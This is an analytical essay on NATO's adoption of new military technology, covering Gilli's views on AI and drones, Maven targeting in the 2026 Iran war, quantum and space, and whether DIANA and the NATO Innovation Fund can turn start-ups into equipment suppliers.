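Lanata and Gilli disagree less about what NATO should do. Lanata thinks the hard part is changing organisations, habits and procedures, which is close to Gilli's point about complements. But Lanata wants NATO to focus on speed, because commercial software may be obsolete before armed forces have bought it. He calls ethical reflection essential but says it "must not slow us down" in research. Gilli's 2019 argument suggests less urgency, because if AI takes decades to change war, NATO can accept some delay while it decides what its machines are allowed to do.

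NATO's own use of AI has so far been closer to Gilli's forecast than to Lanata's. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly describes office work. Its most developed example, AI FELIX, labels incoming documents and sends them to the right staff, which cut processing time by 80%. Another program, AIDA, answers questions from files on NATO's classified network. ACT was also working on tools for intelligence analysis and wargames, but many were still prototypes or plans.

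### People, machines and consensus

In November 2020 Gilli was rapporteur for a group of experts who discussed AI at an ACT conference. His report, published in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, 2021), summarises the participants' views, which are not necessarily his own. The participants disagreed on whether AI was a revolution or an evolution. Some thought NATO would have to change gradually in any case, because it decides by consensus.

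Participants did not expect AI to make decisions for the North Atlantic Council or the Nuclear Planning Group any time soon. People are reluctant to give up control. Machine learning also works by finding patterns in large amounts of data, while political decisions often rest on judgement that is hard to turn into data. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace the Council, but it could still shape the Council's decisions by filtering what ministers see.

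The Allies also have different rules on privacy and data sharing, which limits the data NATO can use to train its systems. The group discussed whether NATO could provide cloud computing to its members, as it already provides surveillance aircraft. It also discussed a recent NATO Defense College report, probably *NATO-Mation*, which suggested an AI "champion" within NATO. The champion would run small projects to check that the technology worked and then help train the Allies.

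Gilli (2019) also edited *The Brain and the Processor*, the volume on human-machine interaction, which includes a chapter by Hill and his colleague Nadia Marsan on international law and military AI. In his 2025 slides Gilli connects the subject to labour economics through the Baumol effect, the tendency for work that machines can't speed up to become relatively more expensive. He argues that war still involves suffering, so people willing to endure it will cost more to train and keep.

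### Are drones a revolution?

Gilli has studied autonomy mainly through drones. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reject enthusiasts' claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak armed forces against strong ones, and reduce the need for ground troops. They describe air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders, in which drones, like any other aircraft, have to avoid detection by air defences to survive.

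The study tested the idea on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In an earlier version, Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) had found that drones did not favour the attacker in these wars, close the gap between strong and weak forces, or replace close combat. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* adds that drones worked well only when skilled forces used them against much weaker enemies, and concludes that Western armed forces don't need radical change. One difficulty with this reasoning is that a sceptic can explain almost any drone success by pointing to weak defences.

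Ukraine was a harder test, because both sides had serious air defences. The evidence on large drones supported the theory. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who gave the American Gray Eagle a 90% chance of being shot down by Russian defences. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield, but in an evolutionary way. Most were small, had human pilots and were not widely networked. Neither side gained a decisive edge, because each kept adapting to the other.

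Small drones have since become much more important. By 2025 Ukrainian estimates attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Some models now steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the operator has chosen, which makes jamming less effective. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, used drones and missiles to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. This is evidence that drones can help a weaker side.

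The theory is compatible with much of this evidence. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) limits the claim to large armed drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. The front lines in Ukraine also moved slowly, so drones did not give attackers an easy victory. The advice against radical change now looks weaker, because armies have to protect every vehicle and supply route near the front from cheap drones. NATO's counter-drone plan of July 2026 shows how expensive this can be.

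CEPA, another Washington think tank, says most NATO systems keep a person in control. It wants common standards for systems that act on their own unless a person stops them, and it believes AI could revolutionise the Alliance's work. One of its examples is weak support for this belief, because it describes a deception that didn't need AI. In 2014 a false call told a Ukrainian commander's mother that her son was in hospital. When she rang him, Russian forces located his phone and killed him with artillery.

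### AI targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a better test of AI in combat. Maven, now a targeting system supplied by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Project Maven had taken nine years to reach this point, which is slow for software but much faster than the century Gilli allowed for steam. The United States also had the complements, including satellites, secure networks and trained staff, so the case supports his view that AI helps prepared forces most.

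One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the cause is still in dispute.

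If the officials are right, the missing complement was up-to-date intelligence, as Gilli's theory would suggest. But the case would also count against his expectation that competent armed forces would deal with the risks before using a system. A military under pressure to strike quickly may use one before fixing the problems around it. This matters to NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in March 2025.

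### Quantum technologies and space

Gilli has written little about quantum technologies. None of his main technology papers is about them, though the December 2019 brief mentions quantum computing. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says these technologies are moving rapidly out of the laboratory, with effects on encryption, sensing and timing.

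Codebreaking could be an exception to Gilli's argument. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and a rival might need only one working machine, kept secret, rather than enough to equip an army. The rival could also store intercepted messages now and read them once it has the machine. NATO's best protection is to change its encryption before such a machine exists.

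Gilli's comments on space are also brief and mostly concern communications. His slides list commercial satellite links among the features of the war in Ukraine, alongside drones and long-range artillery. Ukraine's armed forces could rent a satellite service that once only a great power could have built, but they relied heavily on one American company, SpaceX, to keep it running. Missiroli also saw space mainly as a support for activity on the ground, and in 2021 he thought weapons in orbit unlikely.

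## Can DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund turn inventions into equipment?

A new technology makes NATO stronger only once armed forces buy it and learn to use it. NATO has created two bodies to help start-ups reach that stage. DIANA trains them and gives them small grants, and the NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in them. Both were about to begin work in July 2023, when Gilli published *Beyond Vilnius* (Gilli, 2023), a commentary for the Milan institute ISPI. He argued that they could not succeed unless governments also changed how they buy equipment.

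### How DIANA works

According to the Alliance's own auditors in the *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), all 32 Allies belong to DIANA and share its costs in the same proportions as NATO's common funding. The German Marshall Fund had feared that some would stay out. DIANA had a budget of €30 million in 2024 and asked the Allies for €50 million for 2025. Some Allies pay late, and at the end of 2024 they still owed about €7.4 million for 2023 and 2024.

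DIANA publishes "challenges", which describe problems it wants solved, and firms propose solutions. Under its charter, it should run a challenge only if NATO or several Allies are likely to adopt the results and the product is likely to sell commercially. A firm that wins a place gets €100,000, according to NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*, and six months of training. It also meets mentors, investors and military users. DIANA's network has 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*.

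For 2026, DIANA chose 150 firms from 24 countries (NATO DIANA, 2025) out of more than 3,600 proposals, or about one in 24. The firms then compete for a second phase, now called Mission Track, which offers another €300,000 and help with finding military buyers. DIANA takes no shares in return. Fifteen firms won Mission Track places in 2026 (NATO DIANA, 2026).

DIANA's first phase has grown much faster than its second. The first three groups had 44, about 73 and 150 firms, but only 10, 14 and 15 of them advanced, so the share that reached the second phase fell from 23% to 10%. A large first phase is a cheap way to search for good ideas, but only the second prepares firms for a sale.

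### How the NATO Innovation Fund works

Canada became the 25th Ally to invest in the NATO Innovation Fund in November 2026, three years after it first said it would. Its commitment of €64.6 million took the fund's total past €1.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*). The United States and France remain outside the fund.

The NATO Innovation Fund can make a first investment of up to €15 million, and a firm must have its headquarters in a participating country, according to the investor database F4 Fund. The NATO fund therefore can't invest in American start-ups, although the firms it backs can still sell to the Pentagon. Lunden (2026), in *NATO Innovation Fund appoints a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson*, reports that it also doesn't invest in firms that work only on defence. This rules out a growing number of European start-ups, possibly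 including some that armed forces need most.

The fund also invests in other venture funds. Its *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026) reports that it had invested in nine by the end of 2025, and that 18 firms in which it invested directly sent it data for that year. By late 2026, the NATO Innovation Fund's *Twenty-five NATO Allies. One mission* reported more than 30 investments and €1.52 billion from co-investors. It's hard to know how much of that money the firms would have raised anyway.

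### What Gilli argued in 2023

Gilli, who has been an expert mentor for DIANA, sees the speed with which the Allies set up the two bodies as a sign of urgency. But he objects that both work on the supply side, while defence firms depend on government orders. If a defence ministry cannot buy quickly and easily from a start-up, the start-up has no business, and investors will hesitate to back it. He expects procurement reform to take time because governments can't simply scrap rules that protect safety, security and value for money.

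Money is the other barrier. A growing firm needs many investors, and venture capital is weaker in Europe than in the United States or China. Gilli wrote that defence start-ups in some NATO countries even struggled to open a bank account. He counted about 650 American start-ups that had reached a value of at least $1 billion over the previous two decades, and fewer than 100 in Europe. Only two of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European.

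His European start-up figure looks low. Atomico, a London venture firm, had counted more than 300 by 2022, including companies that had since been sold or listed on a stock exchange. But the gap with the United States is still large. In March 2026 Lunden wrote that American defence start-ups were together worth more than all of Europe's.

Financing for European defence firms has improved since Gilli wrote. Defence, security and resilience start-ups in Europe raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, according to the data firm Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund. In July 2026 nine banks, including Barclays, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, joined the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) in committing to finance defence. Big banks no longer rule out the whole industry, though a firm of five people may still be unable to get a loan.

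Gilli also worried that start-ups would struggle to find scientists and engineers because of shrinking populations, weak technical education and hostility to defence work. He thought armed forces would have to recruit officers who understand technology, base decisions more on data and less on experience, and experiment more. NATO can't make these changes for its members. EU Cyber Direct's *NATO Defence Innovation and Deep Tech* similarly concluded that the success of DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund depends largely on the Allies.

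### From concept to contract

DIANA can help a lot when engineers have an idea for military equipment but have never met a procurement officer. Their idea might be, for example, a sensor that lets a small drone find its way when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Domenico Sfasciamuro, a founder of the Turin space start-up ORIS, told Il Sole 24 Ore's *Towards the Hague Summit* that the programme helped him understand the military world, where information is hard to find.

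With €100,000 and access to a test centre, the engineers build a prototype. If they are among the one in ten that reach Mission Track, they get another €300,000 and work with soldiers to adapt it. By then they may employ twenty people at a cost of about €2 million a year, so the €400,000 from DIANA would cover less than three months.

They need millions of euros to turn the prototype into a product that a factory can make. The Innovation Fund might invest €5 million and private investors the same amount. This would pay for five years at their present size, but probably two or three once they start production.

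On Gilli's account, the firm now stalls. The soldiers who tested the sensor like it, but they don't control the budget. The defence ministry planned its purchases years ago and has no money set aside for a product that didn't exist then. When it invites bids, it may ask for security clearances, audited accounts and a record of earlier sales. The firm will soon need more money, and new investors will want to see orders.

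A first order might not solve the problem either. If the army buys fifty sensors for a trial, it still has to train people to use and repair them, as Gilli's argument about complements implies. It also has to place a second order if the sensors are to be used beyond the trial.

### The case for the two bodies

NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte argues for the fund on the grounds that it connects the Allies' ambitions with entrepreneurs, new technology and capital, as The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) reports. A ministry can't order a product that nobody has developed, so somebody has to pay for the early work. This is also cheap, since DIANA's €50 million is about 0.004% of what the Allies spent on defence in 2025. One very useful product could justify the whole programme, even though most start-ups fail.

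DIANA also denies that it ignores demand. Its acting managing director, Jyoti Hirani-Driver, says Mission Track responds to "demand signals" from the Allies and the Ankara summit. This is a fair reply to the charge that DIANA works only on supply, but a signal is much weaker than an order, because a government can say it needs a sensor and then not buy any.

### Selling through large contractors

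The Turin firm could instead sell its sensor to a large contractor such as Leonardo, which would build it into a drone that governments already plan to buy. Leonardo has security clearances, lawyers, and the staff to maintain equipment for decades. The ministry would have one supplier to hold responsible if the drone failed.

If experienced teams hold the know-how for complex weapons, as Gilli's theory of imitation suggests, start-ups should often supply parts to those teams. He does not discuss this route in *Beyond Vilnius*. The argument works well for sensors, materials and software that go into fighters or submarines.

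The case for supplying parts to large contractors is less convincing for cheap drones and uncrewed boats, which small firms can build whole. A large contractor may also be slow to fit a part that replaces its own more expensive one, or to help a future competitor. The contractor depends on government orders too. If the ministry takes eight years to buy the contractor's new drone, it will take just as long to buy the small firm's sensor inside it.

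### Who funds, who buys and who specialises

People usually discuss NATO burden-sharing in terms of how much each country spends on defence. For new technology, it also matters who pays for research, who buys the results and whether countries specialise in different products.

At The Hague, the Allies pledged to spend 5% of GDP each year by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence, which covers forces and their equipment. Up to 1.5% of GDP is for related investment, which NATO says includes innovation, the defence industry, civil preparedness and critical infrastructure. The pledge sets no minimum for innovation, so a country could meet the target without buying anything from start-ups.

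The United States spent $838 billion on defense in 2025, about 60% of the Alliance's total, according to Startmag's *Defense spending*. Europe and Canada spent $574 billion. The United States is therefore the customer with the biggest budget, but while it helps pay for DIANA, it is not part of the Innovation Fund.

These sums also support Gilli's emphasis on procurement. If Europe and Canada spent 1% of their defence budgets on products from new firms, those firms would receive more than $5 billion a year. That is over four times the Innovation Fund's entire capital, which has to last many years.

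The Rapid Adoption Action Plan addresses procurement more directly, but its 24-month target is a political commitment. The plan does not change national procurement law, and a ministry that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

Gilli and his brother recommended in 2019 that small countries specialise, which they can do only if other countries buy their products. The NATO Innovation Fund cites Kelluu, a Finnish firm that builds surveillance airships, as an example of the path it wants companies to follow. Kelluu went through DIANA, won the fund's backing and is now expanding to Canada. This is encouraging, but expanding to Canada does not guarantee Canadian orders, because governments often prefer to spend defence money at home, where it creates jobs.

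Some of Europe's largest gaps are also in equipment that few start-ups can supply. Europe depends on Washington for satellite intelligence, aerial refuelling and the suppression of enemy air defences. Piccioli (2026) asked Gilli about these capabilities in *Theory of Victory, cosa c’è davvero di nuovo nella strategia Nato*, an October 2026 interview for the Italian news site Formiche. Gilli replied that NATO is strong because of the United States and that defending it without American help would be very difficult. He thought the outcome of a war might not change, but that the Allies would suffer heavier losses.

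He also doubted how long NATO could fight at high intensity even with American help, given its limits in areas such as ammunition and electronic warfare. An accelerator can do little about ammunition stocks or tanker aircraft, which governments have to order from large manufacturers and wait years to receive. Satellites are a partial exception, because the Innovation Fund has invested in Isar Aerospace, which it describes as the first privately funded European company to reach orbit with a rocket.

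### Results by late 2026

The best test of Gilli's forecast would be to count the supported firms that have won military contracts and list each contract's size and buyer. The public evidence is much less detailed. Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* reports that several firms from DIANA's first group won major contracts or opened factories, but it doesn't give a number or say whether the customers were military. It also includes a warning that some companies have spent heavily on demonstrations that led to nothing further.

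The NATO Innovation Fund names five firms as highlights. One of them, the materials company Uplift360, has a contract with Luxembourg's defence directorate. The Royal Navy has tested quantum sensors from another, Aquark. The strongest evidence of military use is Tekever's surveillance drones, which have flown more than 50,000 hours on operations and are used in Ukraine. But Tekever was founded in 2001 and its drones were in Ukraine before the fund invested, so the fund can't claim most of the credit for their use. The fund also counts more than 100 "adoption campaigns", which seems to measure effort rather than sales.

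NATO's auditors examined DIANA's finances, not whether armed forces use the products. They approved its 2024 accounts after DIANA corrected a first version that listed a €10 million loan it had never received. They also found that DIANA paid start-ups in advance without asking them to show how they spent the money. For test costs, firms had sent only their own invoices, with no proof that they had paid a test centre. The auditors reported no fraud but warned that these weak controls made it more likely.

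DIANA agreed to require financial reports. This is sensible, but it adds paperwork, which is one of the things that puts start-ups off working for governments. Gilli's remark that procurement rules exist for good reasons applies here too.

The Innovation Fund now describes the problem much as Gilli did. In March 2026 it created the post of president and gave it to Ari Kristinn Jónsson, a former NASA scientist who already sat on its board. He told Lunden that the fund had to move on to helping its companies "deploy and get contracts". The NATO Innovation Fund (2026) said in its announcement that it was responsible for ensuring that NATO countries adopt its companies' technology at scale. An investor can introduce companies to buyers and explain what the buyers need, but it can't award contracts on the buyers' behalf.

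Jónsson and the fund's chair, Fiona Murray, briefed the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026. According to NATO (2026), the Council discussed how to strengthen the network of firms and investors that work on defence innovation. Isar's chief executive and a co-founder of the venture firm Expeditions Fund also spoke. The Brussels Times' account of the meeting mentions no new orders or changes to procurement.

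The next day NATO acted on the demand side by opening a marketplace for counter-drone technology, which NATO (2026) says will help the Allies buy faster. The marketplace is part of the $40 billion Drone Edge programme, so it has far more money behind it than DIANA or the Innovation Fund. But it covers only one kind of equipment, and established manufacturers may win most of the orders.
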